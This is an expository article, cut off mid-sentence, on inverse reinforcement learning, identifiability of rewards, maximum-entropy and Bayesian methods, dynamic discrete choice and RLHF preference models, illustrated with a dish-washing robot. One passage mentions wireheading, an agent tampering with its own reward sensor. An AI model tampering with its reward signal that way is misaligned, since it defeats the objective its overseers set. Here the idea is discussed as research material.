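# Inverse reinforcement learning as a precedent for learning a utility from a reward signal

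## Rewards, utilities and the problem of inferring them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward it acts to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that maximises it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Economists had already been estimating the preferences behind people's choices over time, in work known as dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures and find that they use closely related mathematics and face the same difficulty, which is that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour.

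Value learning, a separate line of work, concerns agents that must infer an unknown objective from evidence and act on it. One proposal is that such an agent should treat the rewards it receives as evidence about that objective, instead of as the thing to maximise. The inference then has the same form as in IRL, with reward values in place of actions. IRL is a natural precedent because its researchers have worked out in some detail which reward functions are consistent with a given body of behaviour. Some of the ambiguities they found disappear when the data are reward values, while others remain or take a different form.

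Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler than inferring a reward, but an inferred reward still applies in situations missing from the data. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, whose inferred route preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They also describe an economics study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what would happen under a lower one. Denmark had hardly ever varied the tax, so there was little past behaviour to copy.

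### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models decision making as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

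A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return one should expect on starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Writing $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the values under such a policy, we have

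$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

This is the Bellman equation. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and an optimal agent always picks an action with the highest value.

In a small example, a household robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the hall it can clear the dishes, which earns a reward of 1 and takes it to the kitchen, or wait, which earns 0 and keeps it there. In the kitchen it can wash, which earns 1 and keeps it there, or leave, which earns 0 and returns it to the hall.

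| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Clear dishes | 1 | Kitchen | 10 |
| Hall | Wait | 0 | Hall | 9 |
| Kitchen | Wash | 1 | Kitchen | 10 |
| Kitchen | Leave | 0 | Hall | 9 |

The optimal policy is to clear in the hall and wash in the kitchen. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its return from either room is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. No policy can do better, since no step gives a reward above 1. Waiting once or leaving the kitchen, and then behaving optimally, earns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. An idle step in either room therefore lowers the return by 1.

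### Reward function, reward signal and utility

The word "reward" can refer to several things, which the dishes example has not yet distinguished. The reward function is the part of a model that assigns the rewards whose discounted sum the agent supposedly maximises. The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives, for example from a camera above the sink that outputs 1 when it detects a clean plate. The utility function is the true objective, which measures how good each state of the world is regardless of the camera's output. If someone tapes a photograph of clean plates over the lens, the signal stays at 1 while the dishes stay dirty.

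In the usual textbook treatment, the environment gives the agent its reward, so the reward function and the reward signal are the same by definition. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the agent instead computes its reward from its own actions and observations. Those observations may include a designated reward signal, and the reward function may simply copy it, but it doesn't have to.

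*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) separates the case where the agent holds the preferences that define the goal from the case where a designer holds them and builds an agent to pursue them. The robot with the camera belongs to the second case, as does the formal model in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). In that model, a principal with utility function $u^*$ observes the state $s$ and issues the true reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives only a reward signal $r$, which equals $u^*(s)$ unless something in the state has altered it, for instance because the agent has tampered with its own sensor (the "wireheading" of the title).

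### One inference problem

Let $u$ be a candidate for the unknown utility and let $y$ be a piece of data that arrives in state $s$. An observation model $P(y \mid s,u)$ gives the probability of that datum if $u$ were the true utility. With a prior probability $P(u)$ for each candidate, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(u \mid s,y) = \frac{P(u)\,P(y \mid s,u)}{\sum_{u'} P(u')\,P(y \mid s,u')}.$$

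Each additional data point multiplies the expression by another factor of the same kind. The formula assumes that the state alone gives no information about $u$, which Everitt and Hutter build into their definitions. If the utility also depends on the agent's last action, that action counts as part of the state.

In IRL, $y$ is an action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that the data consist of states, actions and next states with no rewards among them, and that this omission is what makes the problem inverse. The observation model is then a behavioural model, an account of how an agent with a given reward would act. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put the problem in Bayesian form and use a softmax model:

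$$P(a \mid s,u) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, Q^*_u(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\eta\, Q^*_u(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*_u$ is the optimal action value when $u$ is the reward, and $\eta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\eta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\eta$ grows its choices approach optimal. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also show that the transition probabilities cancel out of the posterior. The observer still needs these probabilities to compute $Q^*_u$, but the state the agent lands in after an action is no evidence about $u$.

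In learning from reward, $y$ is a number. Everitt and Hutter start from the simplest observation model, which gives probability 1 to $y = u(s)$ and 0 to every other value.

Suppose an observer of the dish robot considers three candidates equally likely. Under "dishes", the rewards are those in the table. Under "idling", the rewards are reversed, so waiting and leaving earn 1 while clearing and washing earn 0. Under "running costs", the rewards in the table still apply, but every step also subtracts 2 for the noise and electricity the household has to bear, so clearing and washing come to −1 and the other actions to −2.

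The observer sees the robot clear the dishes and models it as a softmax agent with $\eta = 1$. Under "dishes", the action values are 10 for clearing and 9 for the alternative, so clearing has probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. Under "idling", the two values are swapped and the probability is 0.27. Under "running costs", the values are −10 and −11. The gap is still 1, so the probability is again 0.73. The posterior is therefore 0.42 for "dishes", 0.42 for "running costs" and 0.16 for "idling".

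Suppose the observer instead receives a reward signal that matches the true utility. After the robot clears the dishes, the signal is 1 under "dishes", 0 under "idling" and −1 under "running costs". A single reading is enough to identify the true utility, but only because the observation model rules out any error in the signal. That is an assumption about the world, just as the softmax rule is.

### What more data can settle

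Further observation reduces only part of the uncertainty that the observer has after one action. After ten steps of clearing and washing without a lapse, the odds of "dishes" against "idling" have grown to $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. But the odds of "dishes" against "running costs" stay at whatever the prior set, here 1 to 1, even after a million steps, because every action in every state has the same probability under both candidates.

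A utility is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. Otherwise, the candidates fall into equivalence classes, which are sets of reward functions that fit any possible data of that kind equally well. "Dishes" and "running costs" are in the same class when the data are softmax actions in these two rooms, but not when the data are faithful reward signals. Whether a utility is identifiable therefore depends on the kind of data and the observation model.

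The two sorts of ambiguity are easy to confuse in practice. If the robot never left the hall, the observer would know little about its reward in the kitchen, but a longer or more varied record could fix that. More of the same data cannot distinguish between rewards in the same equivalence class. Researchers often choose among these by imposing a normalisation, a convention such as setting the reward of one reference action to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) first describes the whole class of rewards that produce the same softmax policy and then uses a normalisation to single out one member. This gives a unique answer without adding evidence, so the true reward may be a different member of the class unless there is some independent reason to believe the convention.

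### Why some ambiguity is harmless

Often it doesn't matter which member is the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. Let $f(R)$ be everything that unlimited data of some kind would show if $R$ were the true reward, and let $g(R)$ be whatever one wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose when

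$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. Someone who only wants a good policy for the hall and kitchen has no need to choose between "dishes" and "running costs", since clearing and washing is optimal under both.

The purpose can change, though. Suppose the hall has a switch that turns the robot off for good, with reward 0 from then on. Under "dishes", carrying on is worth 10, so the robot should leave the switch alone. Under "running costs", carrying on is worth −10, so it should switch itself off at once. The old behavioural data fit both candidates as well as before, but what the robot should do now depends on which one is correct.

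Some of the ambiguity comes from the notion of utility itself. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that ranks lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. They imposed four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its ranking has no cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. And for any outcome that falls between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good. An agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if $u$ represents the agent's ranking, the functions that also represent it are exactly those of the form $\alpha u + b$, with $\alpha$ positive and $b$ any constant.

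The freedom in such a function comes from the arbitrary choice of utilities for two outcomes, after which the owner's preferences determine the rest. We can give a clean kitchen utility 1 and a floor of smashed crockery utility 0. If the owner is indifferent between a half-washed pile and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the clean kitchen and a 0.3 chance of the smashed crockery, the half-washed pile has utility 0.7. Someone who started with 100 and 20 instead would get $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 20 = 76$ for the pile, and would rank every gamble in the same order.

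This also explains why the switch made such a difference. A penalty of 2 per step, discounted at 0.9, lowers the return of every history that runs forever by 20. In the two rooms without a switch, all histories run forever, so the penalty is an added constant in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense and doesn't affect any choice. A history that ends early loses less than 20, so the shift is no longer the same for every history. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, likewise notes that constant shifts of reward are harmless only where the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. Bowling and colleagues reach a matching theorem by adding a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next, which lets a reward for each step express the agent's goal. Their agent compares histories of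 different lengths, including the empty one, whose utility they set at 0. The per-step reward is then unique up to a positive scale, with no constant left to add.

These results assume that one knows the agent's preferences among all lotteries. Someone watching a robot in two rooms knows far less, so they face further ambiguities. The best known is potential shaping, which adds to a reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

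Even the arbitrary choice of scale is harmless only when there is a single utility. Suppose a learner gives the candidate rewards "dishes" and "idling" a probability of one half each and acts on their average. Clearing and waiting both have an average reward of 0.5, so the learner is indifferent. Multiplying every reward under "idling" by 10 would not change how an agent with that reward ranks its options, but it raises the average for waiting to 5, so the learner waits. Averaging over candidates requires a common unit, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not supply.

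## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from behaviour

Russell (1998) posed IRL as a research problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to an introduction on LessWrong, he did so partly because the reward functions of humans and animals can't be observed directly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, his later paper with Ng, gives two motives for IRL, the first being to explain natural behaviour. Without IRL, a biologist who models a foraging bee as a reinforcement learner would have to guess how it weighs nectar against flying time. Lecture slides from McGill (2024) list birdsong as a second example.

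The other motive is to build agents that do a job well when nobody can specify what doing it well means. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, lane choice and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state the right weights. Demonstrating good driving is easier. Ng and Russell thought that a reward would often give "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a list of what to do in every state.

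Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning, dates to 1987, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to decisions with consequences over time. About two decades later, machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same model by a different argument.

### The all-zero reward and the linear programme

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. Let $a_1$ be the action the policy picks in each state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The values under the policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The current reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison between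 actions, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a lecture on the proof. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Ng and Russell remarked that a reward of zero in every state satisfies all these inequalities. An agent that gets zero reward whatever it does can't do better by acting differently, so every policy is optimal, and the all-zero reward can't be used to predict which one the agent will follow. Any other constant reward also satisfies the inequalities, and usually so do many more interesting rewards.

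To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added an objective. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, their linear programme picks the one that maximises

$$\sum_s \Big[ Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}.$$

The first sum is a margin that measures how much worse the best alternative is than the demonstrated action. The second is a penalty that favours rewards equal to zero in most states, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, one could widen the margin indefinitely by scaling up the reward.

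The dish-washing robot example shows how much these additions affect the recovered reward. Let $h$ be the reward for being in the hall and $k$ the reward for being in the kitchen. The observed policy always heads for the kitchen and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are $V(\text{kitchen}) = 10k$ and $V(\text{hall}) = h + 9k$, so the demonstrated action beats the alternative by $0.9(k-h)$ in each room. The behaviour implies only that $k$ is at least $h$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the programme maximises $1.8(k-h) - \lambda(|k|+|h|)$. It returns $k = 1$ and $h = -1$ for any $\lambda$ below 1.8, and zero for both for any $\lambda$ above 1.8. The household might value the kitchen at 1 and be indifferent to the hall, or it might dislike having the robot in either room but mind the hall more. With $\lambda$ below 1.8, the programme would still return 1 and −1 in both cases, because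 those numbers come from the bound and the penalty.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, notes that other heuristics are possible. A lecture on IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes the extra objective as a choice that varies between studies to suit the application.

The margin also causes practical problems. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note that the programme needs a good estimate of the policy everywhere, which is hard to get for states the demonstrator rarely visits. They also note that in some decision problems every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap to maximise. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected to requiring a demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the demonstrator may care about things the observer's model leaves out.

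### Matching feature counts

Tabulating a reward state by state is hopeless for a problem like driving. Abbeel and Ng instead describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as "in the right lane" or "has just collided", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The expected return of a policy is then

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

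The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature counts, which are the expected totals of each feature under that policy, with later occurrences discounted. An observer can estimate the demonstrator's counts, $\mu_E$, by averaging over recorded trajectories.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best policy found so far by the widest margin.
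3. If that margin is no more than a small number $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, there are no weights under which the demonstrator beats everything in the collection by more than $\varepsilon$. Some random mixture of the collected policies then has feature counts within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. If $\pi$ is that mixture and $w^*$ the true weights, also of length at most 1,

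$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

So the apprentice does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, without anyone having to identify that reward. The bound holds for every $w^*$. If two policies have the same discounted feature counts, they earn the same total discounted reward whatever the weights are. For example, the robot that starts in the hall and then stays in the kitchen has discounted counts of 1 for the hall and 9 for the kitchen. Any other policy with those counts also earns exactly $w_{\text{hall}} + 9w_{\text{kitchen}}$, even if both weights are negative.

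Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. In a simpler version, the weights at each round are the demonstrator's feature counts minus those of the current mixture. These weights give the direction in which the next policy should move to close the remaining gap. They shrink as the match improves, and at a perfect match they are all zero, which makes the reward zero everywhere and so consistent with any behaviour.

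The method still learns quickly. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with a feature for each, it approached the expert's performance after a few sample trajectories. A learner that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. Abbeel and Ng also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five, some of them deliberately dangerous. The weights behind three of the learned policies were:

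| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Stay in the middle, ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Abbeel and Ng comment that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. In the last row, the weights make the right lane nearly twice as bad as the left, even though the driver spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane and had no stated preference between the other two. The learned policy still copies the driver well, because a car that stays in the middle lane never has to choose between them.

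### A prior over rewards

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It assumes a softmax demonstrator and returns a posterior distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. With more than a handful of candidate rewards, the sum in Bayes' rule is intractable, so the posterior is approximated by sampling. In the version that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use for their own model, the computer repeatedly draws a candidate reward from the prior, together with a value for the demonstrator's reliability $\eta$. It solves the decision problem for that reward and computes the probability of the observed actions. If the new candidate makes those actions more probable than the current one does, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to the ratio of its likelihood to the current one's. After enough steps, the fraction of steps spent on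 each reward approximates its posterior probability.

Rawat and Rust describe the likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's model as an ordinary softmax, which divides $\exp(\eta Q^*)$ for the chosen action by the sum over all available actions. The formula that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attribute to them omits this division, and they call the choice ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. In the robot example, clearing the dishes has an action value of 10 under "dishes" and −10 under "running costs", so without the division, and with $\eta = 1$, one act of clearing would favour "dishes" by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost half a billion. Dividing by the sum keeps the two candidates exactly level, which is the correct result.

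A posterior shows what the data have left open, but a robot that has to act, or an economist who wants to publish an estimate, often needs a single reward. The choice then depends on the prior. If "dishes" and "running costs" start with equal probability and have the same likelihood, their average is a third reward, which subtracts 1 from every reward in the table. Under this average, a robot that clears and washes earns 0 at every step, so it would be indifferent to a switch that turned it off for good, although both candidates give it a firm preference about the switch.

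Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's earlier margin method amounts to choosing the most probable reward under the posterior, instead of the average, when the prior is Laplacian. The density of this prior falls off exponentially with the absolute size of the reward, so its logarithm is, apart from a constant, the penalty $-\lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$ in the linear programme. The penalty therefore represents a belief, held before seeing any behaviour, that most states have rewards near zero.

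Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested several methods on two kinds of problem, with 100 randomly generated examples of each. The demonstrators chose actions by softmax, so they occasionally made mistakes. Policies from Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's own Bayesian sampler beat the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. A learner that has inferred what the demonstrator was trying to achieve can avoid the demonstrator's mistakes, which imitation can't be expected to do. The test suited their method, since the demonstrators behaved as the sampler assumed. Ramachandran and Amir's approach did less well in the same trials, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that its results depended mostly on the search's starting reward. They blamed its restrictive prior.

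### Maximum entropy

Many policies can have the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no principled way to choose between them. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, because choosing any less random policy would mean assuming some regularity that the data do not support. The idea comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes.

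The mathematics is simplest when actions have certain outcomes. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature counts along a path $\tau$. The most random distribution over paths that has the required average counts turns out to be

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau'))},$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of feature weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. To fit the weights, one makes the observed paths as probable as possible. The logarithm of the probability is $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ minus the logarithm of the denominator, and differentiating the second part gives the average feature counts under the model. The gradient per observed path is therefore

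$$\nabla_\theta = \underbrace{\bar f}_{\text{observed counts}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(\tau)]}_{\text{expected counts}}.$$

Suppose a driver can reach work by motorway or by back roads, with one feature for each, and takes the motorway on 8 mornings out of 10. With both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split. The gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ for the motorway and $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ for the back roads, so the motorway weight goes up and the back-roads weight goes down. The weights stop changing when the model also predicts 8 motorway trips in 10, which happens when the motorway weight is higher by $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

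However, only the difference between the two weights affects the predictions. If both weights start at zero, the procedure ends at 0.69 for the motorway and −0.69 for the back roads. If both start at 10, it ends at 10.69 and 9.31, with the same predictions. A small penalty on large weights would select the first pair. An economist would more likely fix the back roads at zero by convention and report 1.39 for the motorway. The principle of maximum entropy determines a unique policy, but when the features overlap like this, choosing a single reward requires an additional rule.

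When actions have uncertain outcomes, the entropy of whole paths also counts the randomness of the world, which biases the model towards risk. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness of the agent's choices. The resulting policy is a softmax over "soft" action values, for which the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to a smooth version:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

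Each round of fitting solves these equations for the current weights, calculates how often the resulting policy would encounter each feature, and moves the weights along the gradient. Ziebart and colleagues applied the 2008 method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths held back for testing.

### The same model in economics

Rust had reached these equations from a different starting point. An agent that maximises a reward exactly always makes the same choice in the same state, apart from ties, so two people who choose differently in the same circumstances are enough to refute the model. To avoid this, Rust assumed that people see more than the researcher does. Each action $a$ is worth $R(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$ to the person choosing, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a random shock, drawn afresh for each choice, that only that person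 observes. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then averaging over them gives the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation.

Kang proves that when their scales match, the two models give the same distribution over observed states and actions, so no record of behaviour can be used to tell them apart. But they give different explanations for why the driver took the back roads on those two mornings. In the economist's model, she had a reason, perhaps an errand, and was right to go that way, whereas in the maximum entropy model, randomness is part of what she values.

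For a long time the two fields also developed their computational methods separately. Rust's method searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the decision problem for each trial reward in an inner loop, much as maximum entropy IRL does. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided solving the problem again for each one by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to work out the values. Machine-learning researchers, who wanted to handle camera images and robot joints, turned to neural networks and to methods that learn from recorded transitions without a model of the environment.

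Rawat and Rust's survey shows that economists and IRL researchers now borrow techniques from each other. In 2025 Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt published an estimator that combines Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique that updates value estimates from one step to the next. In 2026 Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang used a neural network IRL method to study readers of serialised fiction, with the text of the chapters as part of the state. To get a definite reward, they set the value of giving up the story to zero, a device borrowed from economics. Economists still mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, while IRL researchers mostly want an agent that can do the task.

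### Imitating a demonstrator and knowing its reward

The softmax models rule out the all-zero reward as an explanation for most behaviour, because an agent with that reward would choose at random, and most demonstrators do not. But Rawat and Rust point to another reward that always fits. Set $\hat R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the observed probability of each action. Exponentiating these rewards gives back the probabilities, which sum to 1 in every state, so $V(s) = \log 1 = 0$ everywhere and the softmax policy is exactly $\pi$. For example, a robot that clears the dishes 73 per cent of the time and otherwise waits gets a reward of −0.31 for clearing and −1.31 for waiting.

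This works for any transition probabilities, which makes it useless. Every state has value 0, so the agent never looks ahead. If someone rearranged the house so that clearing the dishes led to a locked cupboard, the reward would still predict clearing 73 per cent of the time. It fits the original data perfectly because it only restates the old behaviour as rewards.

More elaborate methods can go wrong in a similar way. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to fool the classifier. The method scales well, but the classifier's output depends on the environment it was trained in. When Justin Fu and colleagues tried the method in 2018 on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely.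 Their own method is designed to separate the reward from the part of the classifier's output that reflects the environment, and an agent trained on the extracted reward developed a new crawling gait.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* finds the same gap in research on travel. The evidence is strongest for planning across a whole network and for filling in incomplete trajectories, but remains limited for actual interventions and for transfer between networks. A model can reproduce the routes people take now and still wrongly predict what they would do if a bridge closed or a toll went up.

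Models can still predict behaviour well in changed conditions, though. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, as well as the one on serialised fiction. In both, the researchers estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such a prediction tests the assumptions used to choose the reward, at least for that particular change, which a close fit to the control group could not have done.

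## Inferring a reward from comparisons, corrections and other evidence

Besides demonstrating a task, people reveal what they want by comparing options, pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off, giving it instructions and writing rewards for it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret all of these as the same kind of evidence. They treat each as a choice from a set of options, where a person is more likely to choose an option that leads to a higher reward.

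Their model needs two things besides the reward $r$. One is the set of options $C$. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function assigns numbers to trajectories, and a sentence or a push is not a trajectory. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))},$$

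where $r(\psi(c))$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. This is the softmax rule from Bayesian IRL, with options in place of actions. If $\beta$ grows without limit, it turns into a list of inequalities like Ng and Russell's, in which the chosen option is at least as good as every other.

### Comparing two trajectories

Suppose someone in the household watches two recordings of the dish-washing robot, both starting in the hall. In the first, the robot clears the dishes and then washes. In the second, it waits twice. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the three candidate rewards make these predictions:

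| Candidate | Clear, then wash | Wait twice | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 1.9 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Idling | 0 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Running costs | −1.9 | −3.8 | 0.87 |

If she prefers the first recording and the candidates started out equally likely, the probability of "idling" falls to 0.07 and the other two probabilities rise to about 0.465 each. These two stay equal because both recordings last two steps.

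Comparing recordings of different lengths can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the alternative is a recording that stops as soon as the robot has cleared the dishes. Under "dishes", the longer recording is worth 1.9 and the shorter one 1, so she prefers the longer one with probability 0.71. Under "running costs", the totals are −1.9 and −1, so she prefers the longer one with probability 0.29. This works only if she values the missing step at exactly zero and judges the recordings by the rewards collected in them, not by where they leave the robot.

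### Pushes, switches and instructions

The observer knows the options in a comparison because the observer showed them to the person, but has to guess them for most other evidence, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. When someone pushes a moving robot arm, Jeon and colleagues treat every push the person could have given as an option. They map each push to a smoothly deformed version of the planned trajectory that passes through the new point but keeps the original start and end. Under this model, all the options end in the same place, so a push gives no evidence about the goal.

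The evidence an instruction gives also depends on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If the carpet between the door and the desk is spotless, people have presumably been walking around it to keep it clean.

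What can be inferred from a person's use of an off switch depends on the grounding. The person can press the switch or do nothing, and Jeon and colleagues ground pressing it in a trajectory where the robot stays put for the rest of the episode. Suppose the dish robot is in the hall, about to start work, and nobody presses the switch. If standing there earns the same reward as waiting, then over a long run "dishes" gives 10 for working and 0 for standing, while "running costs" gives −10 and −20. Working is better by 10 under both rewards, so leaving the robot on is equally probable under both and isn't evidence for one over the other. But if a robot that is off no longer incurs the running costs, as in the earlier example with a switch, leaving it on is about 22,000 times as probable under "dishes" as under "running costs".

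If pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the observer can multiply their probabilities, even if they are of different kinds. Jeon and colleagues also let a robot choose which kind of evidence to ask for next. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

### Scores for answers to a prompt

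Comparisons are the usual data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

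The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is Jeon and colleagues' rule with two options and $\beta = 1$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by giving each item a positive "strength". An item's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength, and its score is the logarithm of its strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

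If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 0.5, people should prefer A with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would predict the same. The added amount can also differ between prompts. For any function $f$ of the prompt,

$$[r(x,A)+f(x)] - [r(x,B)+f(x)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B),$$

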